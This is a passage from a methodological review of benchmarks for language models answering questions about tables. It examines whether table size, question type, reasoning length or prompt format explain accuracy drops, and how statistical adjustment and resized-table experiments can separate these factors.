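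The paper never combines the two breakdowns, but the totals limit how much of the drop in accuracy calculation could explain. In the most extreme case, all 304 questions about tables over 2,000 tokens need a calculation, as do 59% of the rest. Multiplying that 41-point difference by the 20.1-point accuracy gap between calculation questions and others gives a drop of about 8 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy drops by about 11 points between the two groups, so calculation can't explain all of it if the 20.1-point gap also holds for the paper's own method. The gap is probably smaller for that method, because it can write code for calculations. Other kinds of difficulty, which o1 did not label, could still explain the rest of the drop.

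If models fail because they can't find the data, giving them only the relevant part of the table should raise accuracy. Removing this step from *TableMaster* lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on WikiTQ by 1.7 points. That fits the explanation, but the average mostly reflects tables that were already short. Cutting down a table can also remove cells needed to answer the question, which would hide some of the benefit.

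### Why size seems to matter on WikiTQ but not on TabFact

In *CRAFT*, accuracy fell with table size on WikiTQ but not on the true-or-false statements of TabFact. This could be because the size groups cover different ranges in the two benchmarks. The limits that divide the TabFact tables, 500 and 800 tokens, both fall within the "small" group for WikiTQ. *RUST-BENCH* (Abhyankar, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 1,134 tokens per table in WikiTQ and 587 in TabFact.

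If the different ranges were the whole explanation, the contrast should disappear when both benchmarks use the same size limits. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Potable*, did use the same limits, counting cells instead of tokens. Their method has a model plan its work in stages and write Python code for each stage. These are the results on the WikiTQ test set and the smaller TabFact test set:

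| | Under 50 cells | 50–99 cells | 100 cells or more | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTQ, GPT-4o-mini | 70.2% | 66.2% | 61.6% | −8.6 |
| WikiTQ, Llama 3.1 70B | 71.3% | 68.0% | 61.5% | −9.8 |
| TabFact, GPT-4o-mini | 90.6% | 88.4% | 88.1% | −2.5 |
| TabFact, Llama 3.1 70B | 85.7% | 87.8% | 87.2% | +1.5 |

The contrast remains, so the choice of limits can't be its only cause. The range of table lengths may still contribute, because the top group has no upper limit and probably contains longer tables in WikiTQ than in the other benchmark. The method matters too, since models that read the table directly instead of writing code might show steeper trends on both benchmarks.

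Guessing also shrinks any trend on TabFact. A model that can't find the answer in WikiTQ will almost always be wrong, but on a true-or-false question it has an even chance. If GPT-4o-mini guesses evenly whenever it can't work out the answer, its TabFact scores imply that it solved 81% of the items with small tables and 76% of those with large ones. That is a fall of 5 points instead of the measured 2.5, which is closer to the 8.6 points on WikiTQ. Guessing doesn't explain Llama's result, because its accuracy on TabFact rose slightly with table size.

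The type of statement seems unlikely to explain the flat trend on TabFact. Mao and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini on 8,308 statements that TabFact's builders classed as complex. Accuracy was 82.3% with small tables, 84.0% with medium and 81.5% with large, so the trend is nearly flat even without simple statements.

Complex statements in TabFact don't seem to come with larger tables either. In the smaller test set, where about half the statements are simple, 30% of the items have large tables. In the complex set, the share is between 26% and 29%, a range given because the printed group sizes add up to 300 too many. Since statement complexity and table size are only weakly related, complexity is unlikely to distort the size trend much.

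The WikiTQ results are less reassuring because accuracy also varies with question length. Mao and colleagues class a WikiTQ question as simple if its length is under 50, presumably in characters. GPT-4o-mini scored 69.0% on these questions and 61.1% on longer ones, a gap almost as wide as the one between small and large tables. The paper doesn't report how many long questions go with large tables, so both gaps could partly reflect the same questions.

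The size trend also depends on which WikiTQ questions a researcher uses. On the development set, which has 2,831 separate questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 63.0% with small tables, 65.6% with medium ones and 62.3% with large ones. The drop from small to large was 0.7 points, compared with 8.6 on the test set, although the benchmark, model, method and size limits were the same. Llama still lost 6.6 points on the development set, so the size effect did not disappear there. The margins of error for GPT-4o-mini's two drops are about 5 and 4 points, so chance could explain some of the difference between them but probably not all of it.

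### Tables of up to 85,000 tokens

Abhyankar and colleagues tested much longer tables. Their benchmark has 7,966 questions about 2,031 tables, which list either research grants from the US National Science Foundation or basketball games. Many cells hold whole paragraphs. They grouped the items by token count, from 10,000 to 85,000, and found that accuracy fell steadily as the count rose for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. It fell most steeply beyond roughly 35,000 to 50,000 tokens.

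They point out that these tables fit well within the models' input limits. They blame the difficulty of finding and combining scattered evidence, and an increase in the number of reasoning steps. But if questions about longer tables need more steps for reasons unrelated to length, the number of steps is a confounder.

Abhyankar and colleagues describe size, subject, mixed content and reasoning as "orthogonal" dimensions, but in their data several of these go together:

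| | Sports | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Average rows per table | 45 | 45 |
| Average columns per table | 12 | 28 |
| Average tokens per table | 18,304 | 31,949 |
| Questions written from a single row | 2,712 | 805 |
| Questions written from several rows | 838 | 1,101 |
| Questions with no answer in the table | 132 | 372 |

The mix of subjects almost certainly changes between the size groups, although the paper doesn't report the mix for each group. An average row of a sports table has about 407 tokens, and tables were meant to have at most 100 rows, so the longest sports tables should have only around 41,000 tokens. The groups above 50,000 tokens must therefore consist almost entirely of science tables. This means accuracy falls most steeply at about the size where the benchmark stops including sports tables.

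However, the change of subject doesn't explain the fall in accuracy very well, because the science questions weren't much harder overall. When the models reasoned step by step, all three scored two to three points higher on science than on sports. When they answered directly without examples, the difference was at most about three points in either direction. Adding more science tables to a group should therefore barely lower the models' accuracy on it. If the longest tables are nearly all about science and the models still score well below average on them, long science tables must be harder than shorter science tables.

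This still doesn't show that length is the cause, because longer science tables may come with more questions that draw on several rows or have no answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly declined to answer only 27% of the unanswerable science questions even with step-by-step reasoning, so a few more of them could noticeably lower a group's score. Comparing accuracy by table size on only the answerable science questions would rule out both subject and unanswerable questions as explanations.

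### Finding where failures gather

Many uses of a breakdown don't require knowing why scores differ. *FinSheet-Bench* (2026) reports accuracy file by file for questions about financial spreadsheets. GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 80.4% overall, Claude Opus 4.6 80.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 82.4%. On one larger and more complex file, covering 152 companies and 8 funds, GPT-5.2 and Claude fell to 55% while Gemini stayed at 82%. An investment firm with similar spreadsheets had good reason to choose Gemini, whether the other two models scored lower because of the number of companies or the layout.

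Breakdowns also help developers decide where to look first. In the error counts of Srivastava and colleagues, a fifth to a quarter of the errors are calculation mistakes, most of which a calculator could remove. The group sizes in *TableMaster* show that a high score on WikiTQ is almost no evidence that a model can handle long tables, because only 104 questions are about tables over 4,000 tokens.

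To get closer to causes, researchers would need to know how the factors occur together, which these papers rarely report. None of them gives accuracy for combinations of table size and question type. *TableMaster* already has labels for table size and calculation for all 4,344 WikiTQ questions, so it could report accuracy for each combination of the two without new annotation or model runs.

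## How far statistical adjustment can separate the factors

### Cross-tabulation and matching

An analyst who has a score and a set of labels for every item can adjust the results without running a model again. The simplest way is a cross-tabulation, which gives accuracy for each combination of two factors. Kwok and colleagues pooled three collections of table questions and found that accuracy was low for the smallest tables, peaked in the second-smallest size group, and fell steadily from there. Cross-tabulating size and collection showed that the low accuracy for the smallest tables came from the mix of collections, so it is not evidence that tiny tables are hard to read. MMTU, the collection with the lowest accuracy, supplied 31% of the items in the smallest group, while WikiTQ, with 91% accuracy in that group, supplied only 20%.

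*TabularMath* (2025) cross-tabulates mathematical questions about tables by table complexity (three levels) and the number of variables in the calculation, the two factors that table studies most often confuse. Accuracy is strongly and almost equally related to both. But this comparison depends on the range of each factor, so adding much larger tables to the benchmark could make table complexity look more important without any change in the models.

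Matching is closely related to cross-tabulation. The analyst pairs each large-table item with a small-table item that has the same labels, drops the items without a match and compares accuracy within the pairs. In the invented benchmark from earlier, with 160 lookups and 40 multi-step questions on small tables and the reverse on large ones, this gives 40 pairs of lookups and 40 pairs of multi-step questions. The false gap between the sizes disappears, as it did with the adjustment formula, but 240 of the 400 items go unused. The number of unmatched items grows quickly as labels are added, since ten yes-or-no labels already make 1,024 combinations.

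### A regression model for items

Regression copes with more factors because it assumes a simple form for their effects. Since each answer is either right or wrong, analysts usually choose logistic regression:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁ · size + β₂ · steps + β₃ · finance + u

Here p is the probability of a right answer, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Size is the base-2 logarithm of the table's token count, so it goes up by 1 when that count doubles. Steps is the number of reasoning steps, and finance is 1 if the question needs financial knowledge and 0 otherwise. The last term, u, is a random intercept that takes one value for each table and shifts the odds for every question about that table. These values are assumed to follow a normal distribution with mean zero.

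Suppose the estimate of β₁ is −0.2. Among questions with the same number of steps, the same domain and the same value of u, those with a table twice as large then have odds of a right answer that are e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82 times as high. An 80% chance of a right answer becomes about 77%, and a 50% chance becomes 45%.

The analysis includes a random intercept for each table because questions about the same table are not independent evidence about table size. *RUST-BENCH*, for instance, has about four questions per table. Without the intercept, the analysis would treat each question as if it had its own table, and the margin of error would be too small.

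Differences between items can be very large. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which examines how models give in to pressure from users, fits a random intercept for each item. These intercepts account for about 45% of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained. The odds of the measured outcome differ about fivefold between two items one standard deviation apart.

A random intercept for each table doesn't remove confounding between tables. All questions about a table share its size, so the estimated effect of size, β₁, comes entirely from comparing different tables, and the model assumes that the table intercepts, u, are unrelated to size. If larger tables also have messier headings, β₁ will include some of the harm from messy headings. Giving each table its own freely estimated intercept would avoid that assumption, but those intercepts would also absorb the effect of size, so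 β₁ couldn't be estimated. An intercept for each question template is more useful if the same template occurs with both small and large tables.

Random intercepts work better when the factor of interest varies within an item, because each item can then be compared with itself. *Talked Out of the Truth* tests each item under five pressure conditions, and *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) runs each prompt under several search and modality settings. Ordinary benchmarks don't allow this comparison for table size, which is fixed for each item.

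### Correlated factors and empty combinations

Factors that usually occur together are hard to separate with regression. If two factors have a correlation of r, the margin of error for each one's effect is about 1 / √(1 − r²) times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated.

In the invented benchmark, table size and question type have a correlation of 0.6, which widens the margin of error by a factor of 1.25. The adjusted effect of table size is zero, with a margin of about ±10 points, compared with ±8 if the 400 items were spread evenly over the four combinations of size and type. If only 10 of the 200 small-table questions were multi-step and only 10 of the 200 large-table questions were lookups, the correlation would rise to 0.9 and the margin to more than ±18 points. The researcher would then need about five times as many items to get back to ±8.

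When a benchmark has no questions for some combination of factors, regression fills the gap by assumption and without a warning. Suppose a model gets 90% of lookups right with small tables and 80% with large ones, and 40% of multi-step questions right with large tables. The benchmark has no multi-step questions about small tables. A regression on percentages would apply the same 10-point difference to multi-step questions and predict 50%. A logistic regression would apply the same ratio of the odds (9 to 4) and predict 60%.

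Perfect scores also make statistical adjustment harder. In the telecommunications benchmark *TeleTables*, Qwen3-32B answered 100% of the questions about small tables correctly. The odds for that group are infinite, so an ordinary logistic regression that compares it with other groups has no finite estimate, a problem called separation. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) deals with separation by adding a penalty that pulls extreme coefficients towards zero. This makes the estimate finite, but its size depends partly on the penalty.

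### Comparing answers to the same question

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and its length varies between runs on the same question. Comparing several answers to the same question holds every property of the question fixed, including unrecorded ones. Studies of reasoning length show how much this kind of comparison can change a result.

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested models on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond and 1,500 questions from SuperGPQA, and found that, across questions, longer reasoning chains generally went with lower accuracy. The relation can reverse across models. *MME-Reasoning* (2025) compares ten models on visual logic questions, and those with longer outputs tended to score higher. In the same benchmark, output length rose and accuracy fell as questions became harder, so question difficulty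 alone could produce the pattern that Zeng and colleagues found.

Chain length isn't a reliable measure of difficulty. In most of the comparisons in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), chains were longest on average for questions of medium difficulty and shorter for the hardest ones. An analyst therefore can't control for difficulty by assuming that it rises steadily with chain length.

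*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) compares answers to the same problem. It rescales the answer lengths for each problem so that the shortest is 0 and the longest is 1, then pools the results across problems. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, looked at which questions produce this curve. They repeatedly sampled three Qwen3 models' answers to problems from the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH500. They called a question hard if the model got it right at most 25% of the time, easy if more than 75% of the time, and partially solvable otherwise. For each question, they expressed an answer's length as the number of standard deviations above or below the average length of correct answers. On partially solvable questions, accuracy peaked at or slightly below that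 average and fell for shorter and longer answers. On easy and hard questions, accuracy varied little with length.

Part of that contrast arises because accuracy has little room to vary with length or anything else when a model almost always gets a question right. The way He and colleagues measure length could also exaggerate the peak. If a question has only three correct answers, none of their lengths can be more than about 1.4 standard deviations from their own average, while a wrong answer's length can be any distance from it. Accuracy would then seem to fall at extreme lengths even if length had no effect. This distortion shrinks as the number of correct answers per question grows.

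Even a perfect within-question comparison can't show whether a long reasoning chain causes a wrong answer, because nobody assigned the chain lengths. A model that makes an early mistake may run into a contradiction, go back and try again. In that case, the mistake causes both the long chain and the wrong answer, and cutting the chain short wouldn't help.

He and colleagues also intervened on length by training a model with a reward for shorter answers. Its chains became shorter on questions of every difficulty, and accuracy improved on a notable share of the partially solvable ones. However, training changes more than length. When they continued training a 4-billion-parameter model, the chains grew longer again, mainly in wrong answers. Some of the improvement may also be due to chance, because a question that the original model got right in 30% of a limited number of samples may have scored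 low through bad luck, and would tend to score higher on a second test of the same model.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) assigns length more directly, by instructing models to reason at five different lengths. On 14 control questions with well-defined answers, accuracy stayed near 82% at every length, and chance could easily explain the 1.7-point drop from shortest to longest. On the study's other questions, longer reasoning lowered accuracy overall, though one model showed the opposite trend. Fourteen questions are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the result makes it doubtful that longer reasoning lowers accuracy in general.

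### Equal preparation for every model

Models that answer the same items still differ in their training, and companies rarely disclose the details. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found a case where regression alone would have given the wrong explanation.

They tested 56 base models, which had not yet gone through the usual training to follow instructions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems. For each, they fitted

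A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computing power. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Newer models might score higher because they have better designs or because their developers included more training material resembling the tests. Adjusting for the second possibility would require a record of how much of this material each model was trained on. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had no such record, so they gave every model the same further training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more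 than the newer ones, leaving a difference of about half a point on each test.

Giving every model enough extra practice can even out differences in earlier exposure without anyone measuring them, as long as the benefit of practice levels off. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this using only older models. Giving some of them extra practice created gaps of 9 and 22 points, and giving all of them further practice removed those gaps.

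Another test changed only the format of the questions. In the standard versions of ARC and HellaSwag, two other benchmarks, the model doesn't see a list of options, and its answer is whichever option it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had almost no advantage in this format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Similarly, their lead on MMLU nearly vanished without the multiple-choice format. Much of that lead therefore came from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than extra knowledge.

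The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Practising word problems teaches the skill that GSM8K is supposed to measure, so newer models may really have been better at arithmetic reasoning before the older ones caught up. The common training easily erased their lead, but that doesn't show the lead wasn't real. The remaining difference is also uncertain, since the paper's causal analysis estimates it at zero with a margin of about 6 points either way.

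The outcome also depends on the practice material. Newer models kept a lead of 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have ten options, after training on questions that mostly had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut the test questions to four options, the lead fell to 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that, for reasoning tasks, different training sets can give the same base model substantially different scores, so a comparison of models may depend on which set the researcher picks.

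Giving every model the same additional training before testing also changes what the score measures. *No Second Run* (2026) points out that a model's initial performance doesn't necessarily show how efficiently it learns from additional data. A score after training reflects both initial performance and learning efficiency, so it is more useful to someone who plans to fine-tune a model than to someone who wants to use it as it is.

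### Latent abilities and model size

Another approach treats benchmark scores as imperfect signs of abilities that nobody can observe directly. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, applied it to more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They model the probability that model i answers item j of benchmark k correctly as

P(correct) = σ( a · gᵢ + d · sᵢₖ − bⱼ ),

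where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The general ability gᵢ helps on all six benchmarks, and sᵢₖ helps only on benchmark k. The item's difficulty is bⱼ, while a and d give how strongly the item depends on each ability. The same analysis relates the abilities to the model's number of parameters (its size) and type of training after the initial stage, with a random intercept for whoever contributed the model to the leaderboard.

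A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 1.05-unit increase in general ability. After accounting for general ability, model size was clearly related only to MMLU-Pro scores, with a slope of 0.52. The slopes for the other five benchmarks were between −0.08 and 0.13. Larger models do better on one of these, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks called BBH, but almost entirely because they do better on everything. A chart of BBH scores against model size would wrongly suggest an improvement specific to those tasks.

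Hardy and colleagues also measured how consistent the relation with model size was across different groups of models, on a scale where 1 means fully consistent. The result was 0.53 for raw benchmark scores and 0.97 for general ability, although they warn that the two figures are not directly interchangeable. In a separate breakdown of the variation in raw scores, the benchmark accounted for 43%, the contributor for 9% and the model's architecture for 4%.

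A consistent relation can still be confounded. The analysis includes the number of parameters but not the amount of training data, so if larger models tend to receive more data everywhere, the estimated effect of size will include some of the benefit of that data. A factor named after a benchmark also may not correspond to a distinct skill, because flexible versions of the statistical model still fitted well when Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned items to benchmarks.

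The choice of measure mattered most at the top of the ranking. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by general ability instead of leaderboard score, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% of them stayed in the top 10%.

An analyst could use the same kind of model to study table size by making the difficulty bⱼ depend on it, along with the number of steps and the domain. This is again the regression for items, and it relies on the same assumptions.

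### The format of the prompt

Statistical adjustment cannot reveal the effect of a factor that never varies within a benchmark. The format in which a model receives a table is usually such a factor, but *The Mighty ToRR*, a benchmark by Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025), varies it deliberately. They ran 14 models on about 100 examples from each of ten table datasets. Each example appeared in 35 versions, which combined seven text formats, such as JSON and HTML, with five arrangements of the table (the original and four altered ones, for example with shuffled rows).

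No format was consistently best, and the choice of format changed any one model's overall performance by at most 6 points. Yet results for individual examples varied widely. Even for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most robust model, the gap between an example's best and worst score averaged 30 points. Taking the extremes of 35 versions makes this gap larger than comparing two would, but it still shows that a format can help on one example and hurt on another.

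These differences affect which model appears to be better. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measured agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. On FinQA, agreement was 0.35 between rankings from single versions and 0.93 between rankings that each averaged 11 versions. For the benchmark as a whole, 50 examples in two versions gave rankings about as reliable as 100 examples in one. The results of a study of table size that uses only JSON could therefore be different in HTML, and a regression on those results would not show this.

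### What an adjusted estimate depends on

Statistical adjustment requires recorded confounders, overlap (items in each combination of factor values), and a defensible statistical model. Researchers can document overlap by reporting the number of items in each combination, and can test the model's form by fitting a different one, such as a version with an interaction term. They cannot confirm from the data that they have recorded every confounder.

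An analyst can still calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain an observed effect. If the confounder lowers accuracy by the same amount at every table size, the false effect equals that amount multiplied by the difference in how common the confounder is between longer and shorter tables. In *TableMaster*, GPT-4o-mini scored 8.3 points lower on tables over 2,000 tokens than on shorter ones. If needing an unstated formula lowered accuracy by 40 points, it would explain the whole drop if it were about 21 percentage points more common among questions about the longer tables. Whether a difference that large is plausible depends on how people wrote the questions, and reading a sample of them would help to judge it.

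Most published table results lack the labels or the counts of combinations that adjustment needs, so the "cannot be done" of Srivastava and colleagues is a fair description of them. A few new measurements may help more than a lot of existing data. For comparisons between models, *The Partial Testimony of Logs* proves that a small randomized experiment, together with reruns of the models on stored inputs, can be enough to recover how well each model would do. Under the paper's assumptions, the much larger record of ordinary use makes the estimate more precise but isn't needed to make it valid. Existing benchmark scores could similarly add precision to a study that itself changes the size of some tables.

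## Experiments that change the size or layout of real tables

Several research groups have resized real tables and asked models the same question about the small and large versions. This provides a comparison that ordinary benchmarks lack. If a resized table still counts as real-world data, the comparison also tests the claim that isolating a single factor "cannot be done".

### The same question at twelve sizes

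*RADAR* is the most careful of these experiments. For it, Gu and colleagues had 12 data scientists collect public tables with at least 500 rows and 20 columns, clean them by hand where necessary and write questions about them. This produced 53 questions about 27 tables. One example asks for the average fare per mile in a table of taxi rides. The team then made many versions of each table:

1. They marked the columns that the question requires, such as distance and fare, and any others they needed for planting errors in step 4. Every version keeps these columns.
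2. They chose a width of 5, 10 or 20 columns and filled the remaining places with other columns from the same source table.
3. They chose a length of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens and sampled the number of rows that came closest to it.
4. They left the table clean or planted one of five kinds of error, such as a missing distance or a ride that ends before it starts. The errors affect at most 10% of the rows.
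5. A program worked out the correct answer for that version, after removing or repairing the planted errors.

Experts wrote the program in step 5 once for each question, and it runs on a table of any size. The question's wording therefore stays the same as the table grows, and larger tables don't require harder questions.

Some combinations were impossible because, for example, a source table with 500 rows can't supply a version with 800. If every combination existed, the 53 questions would have 3,816 versions, but the benchmark contains 2,980. To study size, Gu and colleagues use 10 questions for which every combination exists: four lengths, three widths and six conditions (one clean, five with errors), or 720 items. This guarantees overlap, but ten questions are a small sample from which to generalize.

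Once the length and width are set, so is the number of rows. If every cell took four tokens, the versions would have these numbers of rows:

| | 5 columns | 10 columns | 20 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 4,000 tokens | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| 8,000 tokens | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| 16,000 tokens | 800 | 400 | 200 |

Gu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, running Gemini both with and without extended reasoning. With direct prompting, accuracy fell as the token count rose, to nearly zero at 16,000 tokens. At the same token count, the models did better on wider tables. Both results suggest that the number of rows is the main difficulty, since longer tables have more rows and, at a fixed token count, wider tables have fewer. The models' written reasoning is consistent with this, because they tended to work through a table one row at a time.

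The design would also allow a cleaner test of width. Tables with 5 columns and 2,000 tokens, 10 columns and 4,000 tokens, and 20 columns and 8,000 tokens all have roughly the same number of rows. If accuracy stayed level across those three, that would mean extra columns do not lower accuracy by themselves.

Adding rows also adds work, because there are more fares to add up and can be more planted errors. The experiment therefore measures the whole effect of adding rows that matter to the answer, including the extra arithmetic. It is much less informative about a question such as "What was the fare of ride R002?", where 399 of the 400 rows are irrelevant.

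A code agent's accuracy stayed fairly stable at every table length and width. The agent's prompt also contained the whole table, so 16,000 tokens of input did little to lower accuracy on these questions as long as the model could use a program for the row-by-row work.

Accuracy was sometimes stable but low. As code agents, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 scored nearly perfectly on clean tables of about 8,000 tokens, but only 41% and 30% when the tables contained contradictory values. A program averages bad data the same way it averages good data, so the model still has to notice that something is wrong.

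In *RADAR*, the effect of table size depends on how the model works and what the researcher holds fixed. Size has a very large effect on a model that reads the table and almost none on one that writes code. At a fixed token count, adding columns appears to help, but only because the table then has fewer rows. Newer models can probably handle longer tables before direct prompting fails, so the 16,000-token mark applies only to the models of 2025.

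### Tables too large to read

In *TableRAG*, Chen, Miculicich and colleagues (2024) enlarged tables much further. They started with 288 true-or-false statements from the TabFact benchmark, with tables averaging 14 rows and 6 columns. They expanded each table to 50 × 50, 100 × 100, 500 × 500 and 1,000 × 1,000 cells, while keeping the statement and the facts it depends on. A language model supplied names for the new columns and rules for filling them, and a program checked that the original answer still held.

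Rows and columns increase together in this design, so the results can't show which of them lowers performance. The padding is also invented, whereas the extra rows in *RADAR* come from the same real table as the rest.

When the model had to read the whole table, the method failed completely on tables of 100 × 100 or larger, because they no longer fitted in the input and Chen and colleagues counted every such case as wrong. They estimated that a table with 200 rows and 100 columns would take more than 40,000 tokens, so a 100 × 100 table would take roughly 20,000. Current models accept far more than that. These failures show the input limits of models at the time and don't measure how well a model reasons over a table that fits.

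The results for the paper's own method are more informative because its prompt stays about the same length however large the table is. The method searches the table for a few relevant column names and cell values, gives the model only those, and lets the model write code for the rest. Accuracy still fell from 83.1% on the original tables to 68.4% at 1,000 × 1,000, and long input cannot explain this loss. A more likely reason is that the search gets harder, since the average number of text columns rises from about 4 to 540 and many of them could look relevant.

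Lucky guesses also make the loss look smaller than it is, as in the TabFact breakdowns. After the same correction for guessing, the method solved 66% of the items with the original tables and 37% with the largest ones.

Code agents were stable in *RADAR* but lost accuracy here. In *RADAR*, the model could see the whole table when it wrote its program, whereas here it had to rely on a search to learn which columns existed. A model that writes code doesn't have to read every row, but it still has to know which columns to use.

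### Finding one cell in a wide table

An experiment in *MMTU* (2025) seems to show that wide tables are hard to read, although the *RADAR* results might suggest the opposite. Xing, He and colleagues took 100 real tables with at least 50 rows and 50 columns, put a simple fact in one cell and asked a model to retrieve it, repeating this for cells all over the table. Accuracy was 0.81 for 50 rows and 5 columns but only 0.43 for 5 rows and 50 columns.

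Every table had at least 50 rows and 50 columns, so these scores must be for different positions of the planted cell (row 50, column 5 in the first case and row 5, column 50 in the second), not for tables of different shapes. The test therefore varies the position of the answer but not the size of the table. Cells far to the right were harder to retrieve than cells far down.

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, August 2026) found no such difficulty in a newer model. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 tables in which only some rows had labels and asked it to predict the rest without tools. In one version, they added a column containing the correct label for every row, so the model only had to notice which column matched the labels and copy it. It did this almost perfectly at most widths, including 60 columns.

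This is a comparison between datasets, because each one kept its own number of columns, but confounding matters less than usual here. To mask harm from width, some other factor would have to make the wide datasets easier by just enough to offset it, and a near-perfect score leaves little harm to offset.

The second test was not shorter either. Its prompts averaged about 33,000 tokens, while half of the tables in the planted-cell test had fewer than about 23,000. The studies also used different tasks and different models, which are more promising explanations.

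The planted-cell test probably gave the model a row and column and asked for the value there, since Xing and colleagues describe a second test, which gives a value and asks for its row and column, as the reverse of the first. To find a value by its position, the model has to count columns, whereas in the copying test it could recognise the right column by its contents.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NEEDLEINATABLE*, compared these two ways of asking on the same collection of 750 tables. A position question might be "What is the cell value in the 3rd row and 4th column?" A content question might ask for the result of a match on a particular date. These are the average scores:

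| | Cell by position | Cell by content |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o | 26.0% | 68.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 35.4% | 49.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.9% | 81.0% |

Llama could find most cells from a description but hardly any from their coordinates. A test that uses coordinates can therefore make it seem that a model can't read a table, even if the model would answer most ordinary questions about it correctly.

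Counting may also explain why accuracy fell as tables grew in another part of the study. Wang and colleagues cropped real tables to fixed sizes from 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 and asked the model for every cell by position. Cells in the middle rows were harder than those in the first and last. But a larger table has larger coordinates, so the model has to count further, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of table size from the effect of a longer count. Asking only for cells in the first eight rows and columns, at every table size, would separate them.

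The 0.81 and 0.43 appear to come from GPT-4o, which is almost two years older than Claude Opus 4.6. Some newer models improved on the planted-cell test, but others did not. GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering, scored 92.0%, while GPT-5-Chat, which does not, scored 54.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.3%, and its non-reasoning relative DeepSeek-V3 scored 44.6%. Step-by-step reasoning seems to matter more than release date, as one would expect if the task is largely counting.

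Both explanations probably contribute. Measuring the effect of each would require running the same model on both tests, and Xing and colleagues do not report results for Claude Opus 4.6.

Garnelo and Czarnecki show that the task matters when the model stays the same. Their main experiment replaced each table's columns with random weighted sums of the originals, varying the number of sums from one to the original number of columns. Conventional prediction methods stayed level or improved as the number of columns grew, because more sums preserve more of the original information. Claude Opus 4.6 got worse, and with about 16 or more columns it did no better on most datasets than always choosing the most common label.

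In a cleaner second version, Garnelo and Czarnecki spread artificial two-column data over as many as 64 columns, each a mixture of the original two. The model's accuracy fell quickly as the number of columns grew, even though the information stayed the same. The same model could therefore copy one column out of 60 but fail when it had to combine 16. A claim that "wide tables are hard" is incomplete without the number of columns the answer depends on.

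### Length without a search

A larger table lengthens the input, makes the relevant cells harder to find, and often contains more of them. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length. They didn't use tables, but their method would be easy to apply to them.

Du and colleagues took short problems that models usually solve and split each one into evidence and a question. In the simplest task, the evidence lists the values of 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three. The other tasks were arithmetic word problems, multiple-choice questions and programming exercises. They put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, and filled the space between with unrelated essays, so the work needed to solve the problem stayed the same at every length.

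To check whether the model could still find the evidence, Du and colleagues asked it in a separate run to recite the evidence and the question word for word, counting a single wrong word as failure. With multiple-choice problems extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 out of 1,000 perfectly, about as many as in the short version, but its accuracy at answering them dropped by 24.2%. Across their experiments, the losses ranged from 13.9% to 85%, all at lengths the models officially support.

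Essays might distract a model even if it can recite the evidence, so Du and colleagues removed the distraction in stages:

- They replaced the essays with blank space. At 30,000 tokens, Llama still lost 48 points on the sums, and the smaller model Mistral 7B lost 30 on the word problems.
- They moved the evidence next to the question and put the blank space before both. Losses still reached 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral, so the distance between evidence and question was not the only problem.
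- They blocked the models' attention to the filler altogether, so that they could process only the evidence and the question. Llama's accuracy on the sums still fell from 97% to 47%.

The last version changed only the question's position relative to the evidence. Du and colleagues suggest that the models may be worse at handling text in positions that are rare in their training data.

The recitation check shows that a model can repeat the evidence when asked, but not that it used the evidence correctly when solving the problem. The blocked-attention version doesn't depend on this check and gives much the same result.

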